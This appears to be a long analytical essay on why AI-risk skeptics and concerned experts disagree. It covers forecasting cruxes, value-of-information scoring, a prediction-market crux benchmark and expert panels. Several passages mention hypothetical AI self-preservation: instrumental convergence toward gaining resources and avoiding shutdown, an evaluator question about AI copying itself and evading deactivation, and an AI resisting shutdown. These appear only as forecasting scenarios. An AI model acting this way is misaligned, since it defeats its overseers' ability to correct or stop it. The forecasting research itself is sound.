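Ignorance of the arguments may matter more among AI researchers in general. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry read more about them. The 2023 skeptics spent weeks on the same arguments and hardly changed their views, which counts against the first explanation, at least for superforecasters.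 Neither study shows how a typical machine-learning researcher would respond to spending weeks on these arguments.

Scientists in other fields also report mixed results from working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What each camp wanted to know

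The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff picked around 11 of the most promising, quickly wrote them up as questions, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. That produced 33 questions. FRI then wrote four questions more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each.

The table shows some of the best questions for each camp, plus one on economic growth. All have deadlines around 2030. Each number is a group median, and the paired percentages are forecasts of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

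| Event | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: if yes / if no | Skeptics: % of max. VOI | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: if yes / if no | Concerned: % of max. VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% |
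| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% |
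| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% | 25% | 25% / 25% | 0% |

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about safety researchers' opinions, seven wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group was slightly more receptive to superforecasters' opinions, but still gave them far less weight than it gave safety researchers' opinions.

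Trusting one's peers this way can be reasonable. If careful people who share your standards become alarmed by 2030, they have probably seen something alarming. But such questions make poor indicators because they don't specify what would alarm those people. If every skeptic is waiting for other skeptics to become alarmed, none of them has named the evidence that would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that, apart from these questions about peers, the two camps' top cruxes did not overlap. That conclusion depends on their decision to rank questions by raw value of information (VOI), which is tiny for anyone who starts with a probability near zero. When questions are ranked by percentage of maximum VOI, the one about what an evaluator might find is second for the skeptics and in the top five for the concerned group.

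The median participant in each camp saw no value in US growth of 4% a year as an AI indicator, although faster economic growth is a popular suggestion for one. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. Others noted that the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s, so growth at that rate would not be very surprising.

Five other questions had a median score of zero in both camps, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Another asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. The wording of that question seems to be at fault. Both camps thought the idea was important, but one concerned participant said such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another couldn't tell who would judge them.

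FRI also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question in the study, at 8.93% of the maximum. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 expected more danger, eight expected less, and four expected no difference. This near-even split makes the question a divergent crux for the median pair of opponents.

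No event on FRI's list would have raised the median skeptic's risk estimate above 1.3%, which is far below the concerned group's starting point. The 1.3% estimate was for a scenario in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. By contrast, an agreed solution to alignment would have been enough to lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 2%.

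### The question that would bring them closest

To find convergent cruxes, FRI paired each skeptic with each concerned participant, which made 121 pairs, and calculated VOD for every pair on every question. These are the median results. A positive number means that a pair should expect to disagree less.

| Event | Expected reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 5.35% |
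| AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car | 2.81% |
| Computing needed for a leading AI result falls a hundredfold within a month | 1.43% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year before 2070 | −5.34% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | −10.33% |

The evaluator question is whether ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project will find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can work out effective ways of copying themselves without help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when running "in the wild". One of its two versions was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while no other question was the best for more than seven.

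The median pair would move closer together only if the evaluator doesn't find these abilities by 2030, which is the likelier outcome. The skeptic in that pair starts at 0.20% and would go to 0.22% if the evaluator found them, or to 0.196% if not. The concerned participant starts at 22.9% and would go to 30.5% or 19.4%, respectively. The gap between them would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30 if the evaluator found the abilities, and shrink to about 19 if it didn't.

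The median skeptic would react more strongly to a positive finding, raising their forecast from 0.10% to 1%. But they saw only a 1% chance of such a finding, so the possibility added little to the expected agreement.

The effect also varies a lot between pairs. The question would remove 23% of the disagreement for one pair, make no difference for many others, and increase the disagreement for a few. Nearly all the skeptics agreed that the finding would be bad news, but one objected that the systems might only barely have the abilities and that the discovery would probably make people work harder on safeguards. The concerned participants were more divided. A few would take the finding as a sign that testing works, others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, and some expected the two effects to cancel out.

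The skeptics and the concerned group diverge most on the question about safety researchers' opinions, where they disagree about whose judgement counts. Including that question in a shared indicator would be a mistake, even though it is the concerned group's favourite.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

With 11 people in each camp, one or two answers can change a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top after the researchers accounted for chance, but that many others could not be reliably ranked against each other. McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions.

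Ten minutes was probably too short for participants to think through the questions. FRI asked about the evaluator's findings twice, with slightly different wording. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of a positive finding after ten minutes and 25% after an hour. The skeptics' median score for the question rose from 0.05% of the maximum to 0.90%. Answers to the question about AI killing increasing numbers of people changed even more. If that happened, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37% in the ten-minute version but lowered it to 17% in the hour-long version. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

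FRI used each person's other answers to calculate their forecast for the case where an event doesn't happen, which can also magnify small errors. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and overstates their forecast for the case where it happens by one percentage point, the calculated forecast will be four points too low. Rounding can also hide small changes, so someone who answers 25% both before and after imagining an event gets a score of zero, even if their forecast would really have moved by half a point.

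The group medians don't fit together as one person's forecasts would, because each median can come from a different person. The tables therefore can't show how a typical participant would reason. On a question about Taiwan and China, for example, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 22% after a yes and 10% after a no, with a 30% chance of a yes. Those numbers imply a current forecast of about 14%, but the group's actual median was between 20% and 25%. They also suggest that the answer would matter a lot, though the question's median score was only 0.04% of the maximum.

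Forecasters may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. When asked to suppose that an AI system had resisted shutdown, a worried forecaster might picture it defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a minor incident that only technically met the criteria. Some of their apparent disagreement about what the event would mean could then come from picturing different events. A separate problem is that forecasters can read a conditional question as being about either what an event would cause or what it would reveal.

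The results seem more encouraging when FRI looks at each person's own best question instead of the group's. The median score was then 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. For example, a skeptic at 1% would score about 9.5% on an event they gave a 20% chance if they would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. So most participants could name something by 2030 that would matter to them, but they named different things. These scores are also probably too high, because the best of more than 30 rough guesses will often be one that was too high by chance.

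The collaboration didn't ask about several events happening together. The superforecasters' answers in the Conditional Trees study suggest this was a serious omission, since four warnings together would have raised their forecast to about 10%. Nobody has asked worried experts how several reassuring events together would change their forecasts.

There is already some evidence that people don't update as they predict. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

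### Why the rest of the gap remains

Most of the disagreement in 2023 was about things that FRI's questions would not settle by 2030. Some of it was about timing. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never.

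The skeptics expected such a long delay because they thought some important jobs would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and companies would take a long time to adopt new systems. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in life satisfaction.

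| When one of these first happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because it lists medians. Over the whole period, the two groups' totals are close, at 30% and 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long run than about this century.

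That seems partly right, but some of the agreement comes from the wider definition. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors doesn't fully explain this gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians for that were 32% and 1%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

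If timing is the main issue, better AI test scores shouldn't change skeptics' minds much, since they already expect very capable AI this century. How quickly AI gains physical abilities and real authority should matter more to them. FRI's robotics question was meant to measure physical abilities, but it scored zero with the median skeptic. One skeptic gave a 75% chance that a robot would assemble the model car by 2030 and wouldn't have changed their forecast whether or not it did. A harder task, or a measure of how far robots had spread through the economy, might have been more informative.

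The two camps also disagreed about whether to treat survival or extinction as the default. Skeptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. If there are five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.24%. Concerned participants tended to list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are three such steps, each with a 90% chance, humanity has a 73% chance of survival, or a 27% risk of extinction. These invented numbers produce results close to the two camps' real forecasts, although none of the individual probabilities is especially pessimistic or optimistic.

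This may also be why single events changed forecasts so little in FRI's studies. If one event convinced the imaginary skeptic that one of the five steps was certain, their forecast would rise from 0.24% to only 0.81%. A second event would raise it to 2.7%, and a fourth to 30%. Someone who reasons this way could truthfully say that no single warning would worry them much, and still become very worried after several.

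## Do beliefs move when the questions are answered?

In 2023, skeptics and worried experts told FRI how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if certain events happened by 2030. Most of those deadlines are still four years away, so nobody can yet compare the changes they predicted with the changes they make. Researchers have results for shorter-term questions. They have measured how betting prices move when a crux resolves, scored some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, and asked one panel the same question twice.

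### Scoring cruxes by market prices

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen. If a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 24 cents, traders as a group seem to think it is about 24% likely. Dai and colleagues built CruxBench, released in September 2026, which uses these prices to test whether language models can think of informative cruxes.

The test covers 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each one, Dai and colleagues randomly picked a period of up to 30 days and gave eight models the same news articles from before it began. Each model then proposed one yes-or-no crux that should resolve within the period. Another model searched the news for how and when the crux resolved, and human checkers agreed with it 92.6% of the time. Each crux's score is the KL divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved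 and the average in the 24 hours after. A crux too vague to resolve scored zero.

VOI depends on how far a forecast would move after a yes and after a no, but a market shows only one of these moves, because each question resolves only one way. Averaging over many questions solves this problem. In FRI's example, the forecaster would go from 20% to 28% after a yes, which had a 35% chance, and to 15.7% after a no. The KL divergence is 0.0265 bits for the first move and 0.0089 bits for the second. If 100 questions like this resolved, about 35 would show the larger number and 65 the smaller one, and their average would be 0.015 bits, which is the VOI. Dai and colleagues therefore treat only a model's average as an estimate of VOI, not the score of any single crux.

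The method assumes that prices match what traders believe and that today's price equals the average of the prices that might follow. It also assumes that yes and no answers occur as often as their true probabilities imply, that the questions are independent enough for an average to be meaningful, and that the price moved because of the crux rather than other news that day.

The second assumption holds up well, since across 2,088 resolutions the later price on average almost exactly equaled the earlier one. The last assumption is the weakest, because prices move all the time. Dai and colleagues therefore calculated what a crux would score if it resolved at a random hour. They also calculated a ceiling by finding the largest price change in each period after the fact.

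| | Average score in bits | Same score as a market moving from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Largest move, found in hindsight | 0.129 | 71% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 | 57% |
| Weakest model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.009 | 56% |
| Random hour | 0.007 | 55% |

Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Dai and colleagues didn't correct for running eight tests, so some of these results could be luck. Picking an hour at random would have scored nearly half as much as the best model. The ceiling is an unfair target because the largest moves include noise and surprises that nobody could have foreseen.

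Newer models would presumably do better, since scores had a 0.90 correlation with general ability across the eight models. But the test can only use questions that resolved after a model's training data ended, so it always lags behind the latest releases.

The cruxes also helped other forecasters somewhat. Dai and colleagues gave three smaller models a crux and its answer, then asked them to forecast the original question. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always saying 50%. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 improved the score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped less, although they had moved prices almost as much. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about public announcements or statements of intent, which can sway traders without revealing much about what will happen. People choosing signals about AI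 could make the same mistake by watching what companies and governments say instead of what they do.

About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline, and the method probably undervalues these. Suppose a market stands at 40%, and traders see a 30% chance of an event within a month that would push it to 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the price should fall to about 31% by the end of the month. But it will fall by a fraction of a point each day, so comparing the prices just before and after the deadline measures only the last day's drop.

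The same thing will happen with AI. If 2030 ends without a dramatic event, a worried expert questioned that week may truthfully report no recent change in belief, because the change came gradually over several years. The right comparison is between the expert's forecast that week and the one they gave when the two camps first wrote the question.

### Arrested, or arrested and charged

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be back by December 31. On October 25, French authorities announced that they had arrested two suspects, and the price rose from about 24% to about 43%. Five of the eight models had proposed cruxes that an arrest alone would settle, and each of these scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was almost the same but also required formal charges. Those came four days later, after traders had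 already adjusted, and the crux scored 0.002 bits.

The stricter wording scored badly because its answer came too late to surprise anyone. It is still at least as informative about the jewels, since someone who had heard no news since the theft would learn at least as much from the charges as from the arrest. Such differences between similar cruxes are common in CruxBench. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both included a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds and 24% got different answers.

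A shared signal about AI could easily have the same fault. Suppose two camps agree to update their beliefs once an official inquiry confirms that an AI system caused some disaster. They would choose an inquiry because it is harder to dispute than a news report. But each camp would probably have updated months earlier, based on its own reading of the news, so the inquiry's report might change their beliefs very little.

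Another example shows a limit of CruxBench's scoring, which measures how far prices moved but ignores the direction. One market concerned whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans, which was in a long contract dispute, would perform again in 2025. Four models proposed cruxes that resolved when the group's return became public, and each crux scored 0.50 bits. One of them, from GPT-5.4, was about formal talks on restarting the group's activities. Another was about whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. They could just as well have announced that they were quitting, so nobody could have said beforehand which way a yes should move the forecast. Two camps that want to commit themselves in advance need to know that direction as well as the size of the move.

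### Predicting one's own cruxes

A forecaster can name a plausible crux that has little to do with why forecasts differ. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They had a model forecast the same event many times, compared the written reasoning behind each pair of forecasts, and identified the factual questions on which the two disagreed. They then checked whether a model could have listed those questions beforehand.

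The events were 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The basketball games are the better test because a model predicting the cruxes of a game had all the scouting reports the forecasts were based on. On the Metaculus questions, it had only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches.

Reber and colleagues pooled the predicted and actual cruxes, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They then randomly reassigned the "predicted" and "actual" labels and counted again. The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less under their real labels than under the random ones.

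Scoring worse than a random shuffle is less damning than it sounds, because the shuffle estimates how much the two lists of cruxes would overlap if both came from the same source. Any consistent difference between the lists lowers the real overlap. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually differed on things like whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Some of the mismatch may therefore be between broad themes and specific facts. Even so, the models were poor at predicting where their own reasoning would split. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast helped, but still missed many of those that appeared when Reber and colleagues compared several forecasts.

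This is a reason for some caution about FRI's interviews and surveys, which also relied on people naming their cruxes in advance. People may be better than these models at identifying their own cruxes, but nobody has run the same comparison on them. Researchers could do so fairly easily by collecting the written reasons of many skeptics and worried experts, looking for factual claims on which the two groups differ, and checking whether those claims match the cruxes that the same people named.

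Neither study provides direct evidence about the two camps. A market has a single price, which can rise because doubters have changed their minds or because believers have put in more money. The price therefore doesn't show whether the two sides disagree less, and it can't be used to calculate a VOD. Reber and colleagues studied differences among forecasts from the same model, rather than among people who have reputations to protect and belong to a camp.

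The time scale is also very different. Every question in CruxBench had resolved by March 2026, so traders who ignored good evidence soon lost money, but someone who does the same with a forecast about 2100 will probably never face the consequences. Markets also qualified only if they were actively traded and their prices weren't stuck within ten points of 0% or 100%. A market priced at a skeptic's forecast of AI catastrophe would have been excluded for being too close to 0%.

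### What happened to the tournament's short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

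Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
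| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the experts understood AI progress better. The four ratios lie between 2.2 and 3.7. The results aren't independent, because anyone who underrated language models in general would have done badly on all four. The combined evidence is therefore probably much closer to a single ratio of 3 or 4 than to the nearly conclusive 65 or so that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were independent.

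The climate questions also weaken the case for the experts. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters said $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air than took place, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. So experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. AI experts may have known something that superforecasters didn't, or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to be the field where that optimism turned out to be right.

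More recent forecasts show the same pattern for AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with views of long-term risk, so a skeptic doesn't have to become more worried about extinction because of any of this. That is weak evidence of no relationship, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Even with all 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.15 in either direction could easily have looked like zero. Still, neither the worried camp nor the skeptics can yet point to a better overall record.

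In the tournament, superforecasters gave about a one-in-forty chance that an AI would win a gold medal by mid-2025, and one did. FRI could also have asked them in 2022 what they would think about extinction if that happened, then compared their answers with their current views. Without those answers, it can't tell whether a superforecaster whose view hasn't changed is ignoring the evidence or never thought that mathematics had much to do with extinction.

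### The same panel, nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same group repeatedly, so it can show whether people change their minds. In summer 2025, panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The panel answered again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the change.

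| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 because superforecasters moved further than experts in the same direction. Months of argument in 2022 had barely changed either group's forecasts of extinction. AI's importance was easier to agree on, though, because a panellist can raise their estimate of it without accepting that AI is dangerous.

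Individual answers were less orderly than the averages. Over the same nine months of AI news, about 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up more than one level, and 11% moved down more than one level.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. FRI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median forecaster in each group gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years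 earlier than experts do.

Some of these forecasts are already close to being passed. When the survey began, the longest software tasks that any model could complete with 80% reliability took human experts about an hour and a half, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

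If forecasters updated perfectly, they would be surprised in both directions about equally often. A run of surprises in the same direction suggests that they have been updating too slowly, although these surprises overlap so much that they shouldn't count as many separate pieces of evidence.

Superforecasters change their minds about AI when it improves faster than they expected, but the survey can't show whether their forecasts of catastrophe changed too. Of the superforecasters, 69.8% thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. This is only a hint that people can expect AI to have a greater impact without becoming more alarmed, because someone can expect a positive overall effect and still see a 5% chance of disaster. The survey also can't show which events changed the panellists' ratings, because nobody had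 recorded in 2025 which events would.

### What rapid progress would tell the median expert

The panel did make forecasts about catastrophe in its next survey, in May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches the best humans in the rapid one. The last column comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which gives the experts' forecasts for two of the dates without assuming a scenario.

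| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | not given |

These numbers are almost enough to calculate how informative the pace of progress would be about a catastrophe by 2050. Only the probability of rapid progress is missing. In 2025, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Their figures were 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow and the rest for moderate. These aren't probabilities of the scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction on this point. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 20% for rapid if they expected a fifth of the panel to call it that.

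If the risk is 5% with rapid progress and at least 1% otherwise, an overall forecast of 2% allows at most a 25% chance of rapid progress. At 25%, learning in 2030 whether progress had been rapid would be worth about 6.5% of the maximum VOI for a catastrophe by 2050. At 23% it would be worth 5.7%, and at 10% about 2%. For a catastrophe by 2100, the value depends on how dangerous the median expert thinks moderate progress would be. It is between about 3.5% and 8% of the maximum if the 2025 shares are used as probabilities and the risk under moderate progress is anywhere from 2% to 10%.

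That is more than capability milestones scored in 2023. The question about an evaluator's findings, for example, scored only about 1% with the median member of each camp. Part of the difference is probably real. FRI's rapid scenario combines many achievements, including physical ones, and superforecasters in the Conditional Trees study also reacted much more strongly to several events than to one. People also seem to agree on which way faster progress would move the risk, whereas in 2023 they disagreed about the direction for explosive economic growth. In their written reasons, both optimistic and pessimistic panellists thought faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

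Some of the difference probably also comes from the method. Asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress encourages people to give clearly different numbers. The calculation also combines medians from different questions and different years as if they belonged to one person. The median expert, at around 2% for 2050, belongs to neither camp, so the result doesn't show what either camp would learn.

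FRI's summary gives catastrophe forecasts only for experts, so it omits the most important figures for the skeptical side, which would show how much rapid progress would raise the median superforecaster's estimate. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% for 2050 agreed with the median expert about how strongly rapid progress points towards catastrophe. The expert's numbers, including a 23% chance of rapid progress, imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Rapid progress would then raise the skeptic's estimate to 0.26% and the expert's from 2% to 5%, widening the gap between them from 1.9 to 4.7 percentage points. Without rapid progress, the gap would shrink to about 1 point.

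Whether rapid progress has occurred is also hard to judge. The panel will vote in 2030 on which scenario fits best, and the vote could split along the panelists' existing disagreements about AI. If AI surpasses the best humans at nearly everything by then, there may be little time left to act on the warning. Single milestones arrive earlier and are easier to judge, but each is less valuable as a signal.

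The same institute has started to collect forecasts that would allow a more direct test, although they come from AI models. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate catastrophic risks. The models answer again every week and also make conditional forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Such forecasts now deserve to be taken seriously on ordinary questions, where AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). But Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

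With weekly forecasts, researchers could check whether a model's forecast after a surprising advance matched what the model had earlier predicted it would be. Neither the skeptics nor the worried experts have taken such a test yet. Passing would show only that the model's forecasts were consistent, since a model could update exactly as it had predicted and still be wrong about the risk. Skeptics would also have no obligation to change their own forecasts to match.

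## Joint statements, bets and the argument that no signal will suffice

FRI's reports don't name most of its forecasters, so few people would notice if one of them failed to update as promised. Several prominent people on opposing sides of the AI debate have signed public predictions, which gives them more to lose, and some have also said what would prove them wrong.

### Rivals who expect the same next few years

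Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change society gradually, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology.

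In July 2025, authors from both sides attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future. They didn't find any, which surprised all of them. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what they agreed on.

Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best humans, only faster and cheaper. If it arrives within a decade, they think the result won't be normal at all. They think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The AI 2027 side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so even they expected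 slower progress than their scenario describes. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them also agreed with most of a skeptic's forecasts for the end of that year.

This makes a convergent crux harder to find, because the best ones are events that one side expects and the other doesn't. The two sides also disagree about what some of the events they both expect would show. AI 2027 treats high scores on certain research-coding benchmarks as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, so they would learn little from the same scores.

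Each side has nevertheless named some results that would count against it, or has made predictions that could fail:

| Result | What it would count against | When anyone could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade | The whole "normal technology" view | Only when it arrives |
| AI improves itself with little human help | The "normal technology" view, though less decisively | Possibly earlier, but first inside AI companies |
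| AI clearly beats trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections | One prediction of the "normal technology" view | Now |
| AI clearly beats trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | One prediction of the "normal technology" view | Now, if people can agree on what those interests are |
| AI falls well short of completing three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | The speed of the AI 2027 scenario | Now |

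The results that would most damage each view come late, and the early ones test only part of it. By Alexander's account, AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting may soon fail. But they write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their central claim is about how technology affects society, not about any particular impact. They could therefore be wrong about forecasting and still reasonably hold the rest of their view.

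The joint essay doesn't say what would convince the AI 2027 authors that AI will remain a normal technology. Slow progress moves their dates back, but the same story could still happen later. Between April and November 2025, their three medians moved back by two, four and two years.

### Why it is hard to meet in the middle

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each account is a set of assumptions about what causes what, rather than one end of a scale, so someone who takes half from each may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

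For example, Alexander considers self-improving AI a central point of disagreement and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They said little about it because they think that the main limits on AI's power are external, such as slow institutions and the need for real-world trials, and that AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. For the same reason, they say that "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and that the disappointing release of GPT-5 shouldn't have persuaded anyone of it.

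That is consistent, and it's a useful warning against choosing a signal just because it is impressive, but it also means many capability milestones can't be cruxes for them. They have proposed turning their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for when AI agents cross the thresholds needed to transform particular fields. They say crossing one would put much more strain on their claims about slow adoption. The joint essay also promised metrics for telling the two futures apart, but no joint list appears to have followed.

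Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks there will be plenty of evidence before strong AGI. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, he worried that people won't update on it because there may be no "obvious smoking guns".

### How AI 2027 graded itself

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assessed the group's own AI 2027 scenario and estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% speed, those 21 months become 32, so the leap would start around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved its range for the leap to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

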